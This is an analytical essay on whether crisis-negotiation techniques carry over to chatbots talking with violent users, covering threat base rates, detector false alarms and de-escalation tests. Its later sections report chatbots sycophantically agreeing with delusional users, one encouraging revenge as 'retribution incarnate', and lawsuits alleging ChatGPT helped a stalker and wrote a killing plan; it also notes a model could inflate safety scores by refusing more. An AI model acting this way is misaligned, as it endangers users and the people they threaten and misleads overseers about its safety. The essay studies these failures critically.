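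A Scottish team took a similar approach to an ultimatum. A person on a bridge said they would jump if the negotiators mentioned their mother again. The negotiators consulted their team leader, Colin Harper, who thought the mother was the most important subject they had. One of them went back, said, "it sounds like your Mom's really important to you", and then stayed silent. The person came off the bridge fairly soon afterwards. The decision was brave, but Harper might describe it very differently if it had gone wrong.

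Small differences in wording can also matter. In *Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis?*, Sikveland and Stokoe (2019) analysed 31 hours of British negotiation from 14 cases. People in crisis were more likely to reject an offer to "talk" than an offer to "speak". Police Scotland has since encouraged its negotiators to try "speak", and to offer to "sort" something rather than offer to "help".

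Garcia (2024), in *Crisis negotiation techniques in interactional context*, examined a single emergency call from a man who had shot his nephew and barricaded himself in their flat with a gun. He said he wanted to talk to somebody before he took his own life. The call taker answered, "talk to me okay?", but almost immediately began another question, and he protested that he was trying to talk to her. She still needed his flat number, and got it. After 20 minutes, she passed him to an officer at the scene. Garcia found that, over the whole call, requests worked better than demands and interrupting him was less effective.

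This research is more convincing than the outcome figures in one respect, because the person's reaction comes seconds after the words that may have caused it. But the researchers mostly measured whether people softened, not whether they survived. Nearly all the people were also suicidal. Kevoe-Feldman argues that a caller who already wants to die won't die because of one challenging question. The argument is weaker if a man is threatening his brother, since a question that makes the man angrier puts his brother at risk.

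### Skipping steps, and negotiating by text

CREST describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested whether negotiators have to show empathy and build rapport before they ask someone to do something, as in the FBI's stairway model. Participants imagined standing on the edge of a bridge and considering suicide while a negotiator texted them. The negotiator took some participants through the usual steps before asking them to come back over the fence, while he asked the others straight away and built the relationship afterwards.

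With the usual order, 55 per cent agreed to move to safety. When the request came first, 32 per cent agreed at once. The stairway therefore seems to be good advice on average, but about a third of people agreed without most of its steps, so those steps aren't always necessary. Asking early also seemed to do little damage, because both groups ended with medium to high levels of empathy, rapport and trust.

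The obvious weakness is that the participants weren't in a crisis. They were only imagining themselves on a bridge, so they had little reason to refuse to climb back over the fence. Most were Dutch or German, and nobody in the scenario threatened another person.

Chance can also matter. Laura Burns, who used to lead negotiator training for Police Scotland, once had to ask a woman on a bridge in Dundee to step back while an ambulance passed on its way to a heart attack patient. The woman, who cared a great deal about helping people, stepped back and then walked off the bridge to safety. Burns hadn't planned this, and it isn't a step in any negotiation model.

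Of the studies here, the Dutch experiment also comes closest to testing a chatbot, because the negotiator's messages were written in advance and sent as text. They got more than half of the participants to agree to move to a safer position. This is encouraging, though agreeing in an experiment is much easier than climbing back over a real fence.

Negotiators rate text as less effective than speech. In the Norfolk and Suffolk records, they used text messages in 13 deployments and online chat in three, and gave text an average effectiveness rating of 2.77, compared with 4.67 for the telephone and 4.47 for talking face to face. These ratings are the negotiators' own impressions, and they may have texted mainly people who wouldn't pick up the phone. Many had also had little preparation for negotiating by text. When Almond and Budden surveyed British negotiators in 2012, 46 per cent had used text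 messages in a crisis, but 98 per cent said their organisation had no policy on it.

Text may suit some people better than a phone call, particularly young people who rarely make calls. A chatbot's users have also chosen to type, unlike a man who gets a text from the police because he has stopped answering. The low ratings are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't show that text works poorly for people who prefer it.

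### Listening and rapport

Poorboy surveyed 115 people, and every negotiator who answered called active listening very or extremely important. 96 per cent said they used it always or very often. But when Webster examined negotiations in 2004, expecting to find plenty of active listening, he found that negotiators used it only occasionally. Either the two groups differed a great deal or negotiators overestimate how often they use it.

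The FBI has shown that people can learn crisis negotiation skills. Agents named emotions and paraphrased more after its two-week course than before, and expert negotiators did both more often than untrained agents. These tests used role-play, so they show that training changes what negotiators say, but not whether it changes what happens to the person in crisis.

The evidence for rapport is better, but most of it comes from police interviews. Interviewers who build rapport get more cooperation and more accurate detail. Similarly, someone who trusts a negotiator may well tell them more about a gun, but the interview findings give less support for concluding that the person will put it down.

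Other popular techniques have even less evidence. Negotiators learn the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, which include people's tendency to return favours and defer to authority. Grubb found no published research that tested these principles in real negotiations, apart from negotiators' own reports of using some of them.

So the case for listening rests mainly on experience, with some support from the studies of recorded talk. That's enough to justify listening to an angry person rather than lecturing or interrogating them, especially since listening has so few drawbacks, but not enough to assume that a model that listens well has made anyone safer.

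### Time, deadlines and ultimatums

Negotiators believe in delay partly because of when violence happens. Miller puts the danger in the first 15 to 45 minutes and again at the surrender, but an early peak doesn't prove that waiting calms people down. Suppose that in 10 of 100 sieges the man is determined to shoot and does so within the first hour, and that the other 90 men were never going to shoot anyone. Violence would fall sharply after the first hour even if waiting had no effect.

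The best evidence that waiting does not always help the police comes from Quebec. In *Predictive Modeling in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, Michaud, St-Yves and Guay (2008) studied incidents that the province's crisis unit handled between 1990 and 2004, using 18 facts about the person and the situation. Where the emergency call came from, and whether the person had barricaded himself at home, helped to predict violence. *'HIGH-RISK'* (2015), an analysis of 534 hostage and barricade incidents, likewise found that the likelihood of violence varied greatly with the combination of risk factors. Police should therefore consider what kind of incident they have before deciding how long to wait.

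Most incidents are short. Half of the Scottish deployments were over within 71 minutes, and the most common length in Norfolk and Suffolk was about an hour. A negotiator usually needs to stall for an evening at most, whereas some people plan an attack over weeks.

None of these researchers tested the advice on deadlines, such as talking about food as a two o'clock deadline approaches. The rule against ultimatums has only indirect support, from Garcia's finding that demands worked less well than requests and from the history of police assaults. The rule is probably right, and negotiators have good reasons to believe it, but no one has tested it directly.

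Negotiators can apply pressure without giving ultimatums. In Dutch and Belgian cases, Ellen Giebels and colleagues found that negotiators relied heavily on kindness, rational argument and direct pressure, which mostly means repeating a request. Appeals to rules were associated with success when the person was acting out of emotion, but with failure when they wanted something specific. A chatbot that says "I'm not allowed to help with that" might therefore have more success with a man in a rage than with one who is calmly looking for an address.

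### What depends on containment

Kidnappings give some idea of how negotiation works without containment, because the police usually don't know where the kidnapper is. Dolnik (2003) argues that the parts of crisis negotiation that work well in sieges don't apply to kidnappings. Giebels and Noelanders found that negotiators used more intimidation in kidnapping and extortion cases and more emotional appeals in sieges.

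A chatbot user who threatens his brother is as free to move as a kidnapper, but he is probably closer in mood to the man behind the door, and he rarely wants a ransom. Trying to intimidate him would make little sense, since the chatbot has no means of doing so.

Listening to the person and challenging him with his own reasons should be least affected by the lack of containment, because both work through what he hears in the next few seconds. Rapport may be affected more, because a chatbot user who dislikes a question can close the app, while a man in a siege has few other people to talk to.

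Delay depends most on containment. If the man is at home with his phone and car keys, another hour helps only if he spends it typing or somebody uses it to reach him or warn his brother.

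## How many threats are carried out, and how many false alarms a chatbot would raise

Before a company sends officers to a man who has threatened his brother, it would help to know how often people carry out such threats. Studies of past attackers can't show this. Peterson and colleagues found that nearly half of the mass shooters they studied had told somebody they meant to do harm, but that doesn't mean nearly half of the people who say this will attack.

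People who make threats far outnumber attackers. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) cites crime surveys in which 1.5 to 2 per cent of people reported being frightened by a threat in the past year. In the United States, that rate would amount to about four million adults a year. By comparison, 79 shooters revealed their intent in more than half a century.

### What happened to people who made threats

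To find out how many threats lead to violence, researchers have to follow people who made threats over time. Warren and colleagues followed people convicted of threats to kill in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994. They also summarise a 1960s study in which the psychiatrist J. M. MacDonald followed psychiatric referrals who had threatened to kill. The largest samples come from schools. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Florida, and the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* describes a smaller study.

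| People followed | For how long | Later violence | Gravest outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 613 people convicted of threats to kill (Warren and colleagues) | About 10 years | 44% had a new conviction for violence | 19 (3%) committed homicide |
| 100 psychiatric referrals (MacDonald) | 5 years | – | 3 committed homicide |
| 14,126 Florida school cases (Kerere and colleagues) | Probably the rest of the school year | 10.9% led to an attack | 38 cases of serious injury |
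| 844 Virginia school cases (University of Virginia) | Probably the rest of the school year | 2.5% of pupils tried to carry out the threat | – |

The homicide rate among the Australian offenders was more than 100 times what chance would predict, but most of the violence did not fulfil the original threat. Only 14 per cent of the offenders went on to harm, stalk or threaten the same person again, and five of the 613 killed the person they had threatened.

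These offenders also differ from most people who type threats to a chatbot. They were convicted in Victoria, where the offence requires that the threat frightened the victim. A man who tells Claude that he could strangle his boss hasn't frightened the boss. For 60 per cent of the group, the threat was a minor part of a case that involved worse crimes, and 64 per cent had a recorded drug or alcohol problem. Even so, a third of those who were convicted mainly or only of the threat and avoided prison were later convicted of violence. The true rates are probably higher, since many assaults never lead to a conviction.

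MacDonald's patients are a closer match, although someone had been worried enough to refer them. Because there were only 100 of them, the true homicide rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 8 per cent. Psychiatric illness alone doesn't explain a rate in that range. *Multiple adverse outcomes following first discharge from inpatient psychiatric care*, a national study, found that 0.17 per cent of patients had committed a homicide within ten years of leaving hospital.

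Many more patients mention killing than enter a study like MacDonald's. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a case report, cites an analysis of American emergency department records in which 0.25 per cent of visits involved thoughts of homicide. With around 140 million visits a year, that is about 350,000 visits. The country has roughly 20,000 homicides a year, so even if every killer had first gone to an emergency department and mentioned such thoughts, more than nine in ten of those visits would not have been followed by a homicide. The best comparison would be people who told a crisis line that they wanted to kill someone, but no published study seems to have followed them.

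School pupils resemble some chatbot users in age and in making threats when they lose their temper. NCJA's *Florida school threat assessments widely successful, study finds* reports that pupils carried out about 6 per cent of the threats in more than 23,000 assessments. *BTAM*, Daviess's (2026) review for the research organisation CNA, found studies with rates from 2.5 to 17 per cent. But somebody had reported these threats and the school usually responded, so the rates measure how often pupils carry out threats after adults step in.

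An "attack" in these studies is usually minor. Daviess describes about 235 attempts at 166 schools in five states, of which seven caused serious injury and 102 caused no injury. So when one pupil tells another "I'll kill you", usually nothing happens, and the next most likely outcome is a scuffle.

### 800 million users and 800 planners

A detector of violent plans has a harder task than a school or a court, because almost nobody it screens is planning anything. The arithmetic is easiest to see with round numbers. All of these are assumptions:

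- A chatbot has 800 million users.
- One user in a million is planning an attack.
- An automated detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.
- Human reviewers keep 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly pass on 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Planners | Other people | Planners as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 800 | About 800 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
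| Flagged by the detector | 720 | About 800,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Referred to the police | 648 | About 40,000 | 1 in 63 |

The company would refer about 40,600 people, and 1.6 per cent of them would be planning an attack. It would also miss 152 planners.

The general formula for the share of referrals that are right is:

*p × s × r ÷ (p × s × r + (1 − p) × f × g)*

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of users who are planning an attack), *s* is the share of planners the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other people it flags. Reviewers then pass on a share *r* of the true cases and a share *g* of the false ones. When *p* is tiny, the result is close to *p × (s ÷ f) × (r ÷ g)*. With the numbers above, that is one in a million × 900 × 18.

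A detector that caught every planner would raise the share of flagged cases that involve real planners only from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. The share would rise to 14 per cent if the detector made a tenth as many false flags, if reviewers forwarded a tenth as many false cases, or if the population had ten times as many planners. The false-flag rate therefore matters most among the things a company can control, though the unknown base rate of planners matters just as much.

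The base rate of one in a million could easily be wrong. The global murder rate was about 6 per 100,000 people in 2022, or 60 in a million, though many killings are unplanned and most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with a chatbot. If one killer in ten planned the killing and mentioned it to a chatbot, the base rate would be about six in a million, and 9 per cent of referrals would be right.

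A statistical model from Warren and colleagues shows how much the base rate matters. It used offenders' age at first conviction, criminal record, mental disorder and drug use to predict violence. It identified 67 per cent of those who later became violent and wrongly flagged 29 per cent of those who did not. Because violence was so common in that group, 64 per cent of the people it flagged did become violent. In a population with one person in a million planning violence, only about two of every million people flagged by an equally accurate model would be planning it.

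The assumptions about errors are fairly generous too. The example applies the 0.1 per cent to users, but a detector reads messages. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a billion daily messages, it would raise a million false alarms a day. Reviewing even the example's 800,000 flags, at ten minutes each, would take about 70 full-time reviewers a year, and Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's team as tiny.

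If the example covered a year, its 40,600 referrals would be about fifty times as many as OpenAI makes at its recent rate of just over 200 a quarter, so OpenAI must be filtering much more strictly than in the example. It reserves in-depth investigations for "a limited subset of cases", which adds a third stage to the two in the example. Each stage removes false alarms but also misses some people who are really planning violence.

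### How accurate the detectors are

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health company that employs most of them. They used 1,800 invented messages, half of which described some kind of crisis. The filter recognised 99.2 per cent of the messages about violence towards others and wrongly put about 0.5 per cent of the rest in that category. These are strong results, but if 800 million users each sent one message that was not about violence towards others, a false-flag rate of 0.5 per cent would still mean four million false flags.

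The researchers ran OpenAI's free moderation tool on the same messages, and its results were very close to the assumptions in the example. It flagged 92 per cent of the messages about violence and one of roughly 900 harmless ones. But the harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and diet, and none came from a thriller writer or a man joking about his boss. On a second set of 794 messages, centred on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless messages and Verily's flagged 14 per cent. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people need to check the flags.

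Threats seem to be especially hard for the OpenAI tool to detect accurately. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores the tool from 0 to 1 on how well it catches each of 13 categories of content without raising false alarms. Threatening harassment has the lowest score, 0.637, compared with 0.875 for violence in general. The tests date from September 2024, and the detectors OpenAI uses on ChatGPT today are presumably better.

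Detectors can also raise false alarms in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to find chatbot replies that facilitated violence. In a check of 20 items, the model flagged all three that most human coders had identified, plus seven that most had rejected. The sample is very small and covers the chatbot's words rather than the user's, but a detector designed to miss as little as possible can be expected to raise many false alarms.

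None of these tests measured whether the writer meant the threat, which is what a referral depends on. "I'm going to kill my brother" is a message about violence, and a detector that labels it so is correct even if the writer has no intention of acting on it. Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. The published figures measure how well software detects people who make threats, and it could be much worse at detecting people who pose them.

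### What improves the odds

Each new warning sign multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by how much more common the sign is among planners than among everyone else. In Almond and colleagues' survey of people who had made threats, planning or preparing an attack was about 3.6 times as common among those who became violent as among the others. In the example, 1.6 per cent of referrals are planners. That share would rise to about 5.5 per cent among referrals with one sign this strong, and to 17 per cent among those with two. The real increases would be smaller, because warning signs tend to occur together and the reviewers will already have noticed some of them.

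A person who is venting usually moves on to another subject, so a threat repeated for weeks is much better evidence that the person is serious than a threat made on a single bad night. The company can check for this in its stored conversations without contacting anyone.

Even with more context, people find these judgements difficult. Kerere and colleagues found that about a third of the threats that Florida schools had judged substantive led to an attack, compared with under a tenth of those judged transient. The smaller Virginia study had found that pupils were 36 times as likely to attempt a substantive threat as a transient one, which now seems to greatly overstate how well the distinction predicts attempts. When researchers had a sample of 148 Virginia cases classified again, the judgements agreed only 70 per cent of the time. The reviewers in the example would have to be very good to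 be wrong about only 5 per cent of false alarms.

**A named target.** A threat to kill an ex-girlfriend is probably more worrying than the same threat against a senator. Warren and colleagues note that studies of threats to public figures mostly found no link with violence, or even a negative one. About three-quarters of the people in their own sample had threatened a partner, relative, acquaintance or colleague. Motive can matter, though, even when the target is a public figure. The editorial *Grievance-fueled violence* describes a study by James and colleagues of 126 people who had contacted or approached public figures in worrying ways. Among those with a grievance, threats were linked to approaching the target, but the researchers found no link when they ignored motive.

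**Access to a weapon.** Owning a gun makes an attack easier, but in the United States, where about a third of adults own one, it is weak evidence that someone is planning an attack. Buying a gun the day after making a threat is better evidence. A user may also lie about guns, as the Florida analyst apparently did.

The model can ask all 800,000 flagged users what happened, which no team of reviewers could do. A user who was joking can say so, but someone planning violence can also claim to be joking. An innocent answer should therefore lower the odds of violence only somewhat, while an answer that the gun is in the car raises them enormously.

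The strongest evidence often comes from outside the chat. In the analyst's case, police got evidence from one visit to his ex-girlfriend that two months of chat logs couldn't provide. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that his threats had spread to her family by then. She told police that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared how he would react. He had since kept contacting her from numbers generated by different apps, and she had saved many of the messages.

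### What a false alarm costs

The analyst pleaded guilty, so OpenAI's report on him was not a false alarm, but his case shows how serious the consequences of a report can be. He faced up to 25 years in prison. 박 reports that he paid $100,000 in bail, lost his job and has to wear an electronic monitor for two years. Wilkins reports that the Lee County woman faces a second-degree felony charge for messages she compared to a diary. The Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody denies that he meant any harm, Rijo notes. If either the woman or the farmer is telling the truth, they have already suffered serious consequences for something they typed.

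Schools have a lot of experience with false alarms. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Student threat assessment*, Virginia schools suspended the pupil in 43 per cent of the cases studied, usually for a short time, though none of the threats led to serious physical harm. Daviess found that police or courts took action in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases in two large studies. The consequences can be much worse without careful assessment. Under the zero-tolerance rules that many schools used before they adopted threat assessment, police arrested a 10-year-old over a joke.

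Small percentages amount to many people at the scale of a chatbot. If the police arrested 2 per cent of the 40,000 people wrongly referred in the example, they would arrest 800 people who were planning nothing, as many as the example has people planning violence.

A company could avoid most false alarms by referring almost nobody, but people can also be harmed when it misses a real threat. In 2013, a Colorado high school judged a pupil with a history of threats to be a "low-level risk". He later killed another pupil and himself.

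### Matching the response to the evidence

A referral that is right one time in 63 may still be worth making. If 63 polite visits by officers prevented one mass shooting, most people would probably accept the other 62 visits, but few would accept 63 arrests. The more a response would harm someone who never intended violence, the more evidence it needs, so a company can act on a weak signal if its response is mild.

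Of all the responses to a possible threat, the model's reply relies on the weakest evidence, and it comes before any reviewer has looked. In the example, 1,111 of every 1,112 people the detector flags aren't planning an attack. The model should therefore reply in a way that a tired man complaining about his boss wouldn't mind, by taking his anger seriously and asking what happened. It can still refuse to give information that would help with an attack, because the refusal would barely affect him. A stern warning or a closed chat would be wrong for nearly everyone who received it.

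Many of these false alarms come from people who need help for another reason. Sixteen of the Australian offenders killed themselves, almost as many as killed someone else. Of MacDonald's 100 patients, four killed themselves and three committed homicide. A model has reason to ask a furious user about suicide, because he may be more likely to kill himself than someone else.

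## Can a chatbot do what a negotiator does?

Current models can easily name an emotion, paraphrase a grievance or ask an open question, as a negotiator would. It is less clear whether these techniques work as well on someone who isn't surrounded by police, or whether a model will keep using them with an angry user who wants it to take their side.

### How a chat differs from a siege

The table sets six features of a chat against three parts of negotiators' practice. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested them individually.

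| In a chat | Rapport | Playing for time | Avoiding ultimatums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No containment | Little changed | Much weaker: the user can prepare or set off | Matters more: nobody can hold a user who defies one |
| No voice | Somewhat weaker | Little changed | Matters more: a typed limit can sound harsher than a spoken one |
| No team | Weaker in long chats | Weaker: nobody else is using the hour | Little changed |
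| No one to send | Mixed: the user has less to fear and less to hope for | Weaker: no help arrives at the end | Matters more: the model can't enforce one |
| The user can leave or open a new chat | Weaker | Weaker | Matters more: leaving costs nothing |
| The user knows the listener is a machine | Unclear | Little changed | Unclear |

Of a negotiator's rules, the one against ultimatums transfers best to a chatbot, because an ultimatum needs a penalty and a chatbot can impose hardly any. "Put the gun away or I'll call the police" is an empty threat in an ordinary chat, where the chatbot can't call anyone. It may be able to close the chat, but that might not matter to a man who is about to leave to attack his brother.

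Rapport is harder to judge. In a text conversation, a chatbot can't hear the slower, lower speech that negotiators take as a sign of progress. Some chatbots can talk, though, and a synthetic voice can influence people. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants' opinions shifted after spoken conversations with a model, even when the researchers hadn't instructed it to persuade them. But changing an opinion is much easier than calming someone in a rage, and someone typing at five in the morning may not want to speak aloud.

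Knowing that the listener is a machine may help by making people less inclined to argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said they saw little point in trying to change an AI's opinion because they thought it had either no real opinion or a fixed one.

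An angry user who thinks nobody is there might put less effort into winning an argument with a chatbot, and might not feel humiliated by backing down. But the same belief could undermine rapport. "I don't want anyone hurt" may mean nothing to the user when a chatbot says it, whereas a negotiator who has stood in the rain for three hours plainly cares.

Software can replace a small part of the team. A secondary negotiator keeps a record so that the negotiator who is talking doesn't forget what was said earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries serve a similar purpose. A separate model trained for safety reasoning summarizes earlier chats, and ChatGPT uses the summaries only if they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

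OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is slightly worrying because a note that wrongly records a gun could affect conversations for as long as OpenAI keeps it. The notes also can't replace the rest of a colleague's work, such as calling the ex-girlfriend or telling the negotiator that the last question went badly.

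### When delay helps the attacker

Playing for time is the negotiator's technique that works least well for a chatbot, because a user who goes quiet may have calmed down or may be preparing for violence. If Claude had calmed the Lee County woman after her first message, her silence would have looked like success, but she allegedly wrote later that she had got a new gun.

A model cannot distinguish a silence of twenty seconds from one of twenty hours unless the product gives it the time of each message.

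Delay during a conversation is different from delay after it. While the man is typing on his sofa, his attention is on the chat, and his anger has a chance to fade. But he could also be typing in a parked car outside his brother's house, so the model needs to find out where he is. Once he puts the phone down, the model has no influence over what he does.

Whether waiting helps depends on what will change in the meantime. A drunk man who agrees to leave it until morning will probably wake up sober, but a man who has been watching the house for two weeks loses nothing by agreeing to wait. A model that doesn't know which man it is talking to should prefer a promise that makes an attack harder, such as leaving the gun with a friend, over a promise to wait.

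People who are preparing an attack can sound perfectly calm, so a company shouldn't postpone its review of a chat because the user sounds calmer. The model can try to stall the user, as long as a reviewer still reads the chat promptly.

### Empathy and agreement

When a man is angry that his brother got the house, a chatbot can reply, "You sound furious that he got the house." This describes the man's feelings, and he can correct it if it's wrong. A slightly different reply, "He stole that house from you," judges a brother the chatbot has never heard from and supports the man's side of the dispute.

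Counsellors who work with men who have been violent to their partners call this mistake collusion. A counsellor colludes by going along with a man's story that his partner provoked him, or that it was only a push. Even a sympathetic laugh at the wrong moment can make him think the counsellor agrees. Counsellors often work in pairs or under supervision partly because collusion is hard to notice in oneself.

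It is hard for a chatbot to avoid siding with the user in a quarrel, because it has only the user's account. Companies also train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with, so models become sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and endorse what they say.

Even researchers find it hard to separate empathy from agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined conversations that users or their families regarded as harmful, and classed more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. One of the most common forms of sycophancy, found in over a third of messages, was the reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show that it has understood. Negotiators learn the same technique. Paraphrasing a grievance does no harm by itself, but in these logs the chatbots often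 went on to tell users how important and exceptional they were.

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) turns the distinction into a rule for models: "Validate emotions, not attacks on others." It is a good rule for the man with the brother. Models can follow it by treating his anger as real and his account of the inheritance as his side of the story.

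Delusions make the rule harder to apply because the emotion comes with a false belief. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a sample user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. In the model reply, ChatGPT says that he is clearly scared, then tells him that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It goes on to suggest breathing exercises and the crisis line, and asks what frightens him most.

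This reply is far better than telling him that the aircraft are real. But it is long, and some clinicians would be slower to contradict him, since he may conclude that ChatGPT is part of the plot. When clinicians rated replies of this sort, they agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. An assessor would also notice that the reply never asks whether he knows who is doing this to him or what he means to do about it. A frightened man who thinks he has identified his persecutor may decide to attack first.

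A model can also dismiss a true account too readily. A woman who says her husband watches her phone and has threatened to leave her with no money may be delusional, or she may be describing an ordinary case of domestic abuse. If the model treats her account as a symptom, it could persuade her to stay with a dangerous man. It can't establish the facts from a chat, but it can acknowledge that being watched is frightening and suggest an advocate who could look into it, without judging whether her account is true or delusional.

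### What chatbots have said to violent and paranoid users

The best collection of real conversations comes from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, researchers used a language model to sort 391,562 messages, most of them from chats with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. They then checked by hand every user message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. The table shows how the chatbots responded.

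| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | To violent thoughts (82 messages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66% | 60% |
| Discouraged harm | 56% | 17% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 10% | 17% or 33% |

(The paper gives both figures for violence: a third in its introduction and chart, and 17 per cent in its text.)

The chatbots acknowledged violent feelings nearly as often as suicidal ones, so they were doing the first part of a negotiator's job. But they discouraged violence less than a third as often as they discouraged suicide. OpenAI had spent longer preparing ChatGPT for suicidal users, which seems to explain the gap.

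One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first. It said that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he should do it with her beside him, as "retribution incarnate". This reply put a step between the man and the attack, which a negotiator might call buying time, but it also accepted his belief, his grievance and his right to revenge. According to the researchers' summaries, a participant with much the same beliefs died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

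The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. People joined the study because something had gone wrong, while people whom a chatbot has talked down have no support group to join and no reason to donate their logs. The 82 messages came from at most 19 people, and one or two of them could have written most. Nobody checked all the chatbots' replies by hand, and in a small sample, the model that sorted the replies had marked too many as facilitating violence.

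The most serious known case ended in August 2025 in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker, beat and strangled his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in the house they shared, and then killed himself. He had posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT.

*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes what those videos and the complaint contain. ChatGPT told Soelberg that he wasn't mentally ill and that he had a divine purpose. It agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. According to the lawsuit, it also said of his supposed enemies, "They're terrified of what happens if you succeed."

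The public chats contain no specific discussion of the man killing his mother or himself. If the missing ones are similar, a rule about threats would never have applied, because there was nothing for a violence classifier to catch and no plan for the model to refuse. The chatbot failed by colluding with him. He was frightened and named his mother as an enemy, and it agreed with him month after month, well before anyone would have thought of a crisis negotiator.

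How far ChatGPT caused the killings is still unresolved. Soelberg chose which conversations to film, and Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. The complaint describes him as already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking but did not address the allegations. It said it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and calms conversations down.

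Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI too. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge let that suit go ahead, reasoning that the risk OpenAI knew of, or should have known of, might have differed between Soelberg's violence towards himself and his violence towards his mother. A chatbot's reply can also address one of these risks without addressing the other. A suggestion to see a doctor might have helped Soelberg, but on its own it would not have warned his mother that she was in danger.

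Two other lawsuits allege that a chatbot went from agreeing with a user to giving practical help. The stalking victim known as Doe says that ChatGPT accepted her ex-boyfriend's view of her and then helped him write false clinical-style reports that called her abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government reports that one of his chats was titled "Violence list expansion". Its article *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks and give her lawyers his chat logs.

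Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises a newer suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. No court has tested either account. If they are right, a model that agrees with a user's grievance is also more likely to help the user act on it, so a chatbot may need to avoid taking sides if it is to refuse such information reliably.

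### What the tests of de-escalation measure

Companies and researchers have started to measure how well models calm people down. OpenAI's October 2025 work with more than 170 clinicians covered psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had no category for harm to others.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported testing ChatGPT on invented high-risk conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually, and counting how often the model replied safely. In long single conversations about harm to others, the rate of safe replies improved by 16 per cent. Across several conversations, it improved by 52 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

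OpenAI didn't give the starting points, so nobody outside the company can tell how good the model now is. A gain of 52 per cent could take it from 20 safe replies in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 91. If these are relative gains in the share of safe replies, the old share across conversations can't have been above 66 per cent, because a 52 per cent gain on anything higher would pass 100. ChatGPT would therefore have failed at least a third of those tests before the update. The tests were deliberately hard, so it presumably did better in ordinary use.

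OpenAI also counts several different kinds of reply as "safe": calming the user, refusing details and steering towards safer alternatives. A model could have raised its score just by refusing more often, which might protect the brother without calming the man.

In a June 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues directly tested whether language models can calm users. They gave three small open models instructions based on Nonviolent Communication, a method for handling conflict that puts feelings and needs ahead of blame. They instructed the models to acknowledge the user's emotions, avoid guessing at other people's motives and ask questions before giving advice. Other language models played users involved in quarrels at work, at home or between neighbours, for five rounds each. Another model then judged whether the user had become calmer or angrier.

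The instructions helped a little in every combination. With the most stubborn simulated users, the share of conversations that got worse fell from 64 to 56 per cent for one model and from 84 to 76 per cent for another. In one example, a model without the instructions answered a complaint with a list of practical solutions, and the user began threatening "consequences". With the instructions, the model opened with "I hear how frustrated you are", and the user moved on to negotiating.

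Negotiators recommend this order, and it is encouraging that a few lines of instructions can produce it. But even with those instructions, most conversations with the stubborn users ended worse than they began. Whether a user was stubborn also depended only on which model played the part, so the result may reflect how Llama imitates an angry person more than how angry people behave. The test also covered only invented quarrels in which nobody had a gun.

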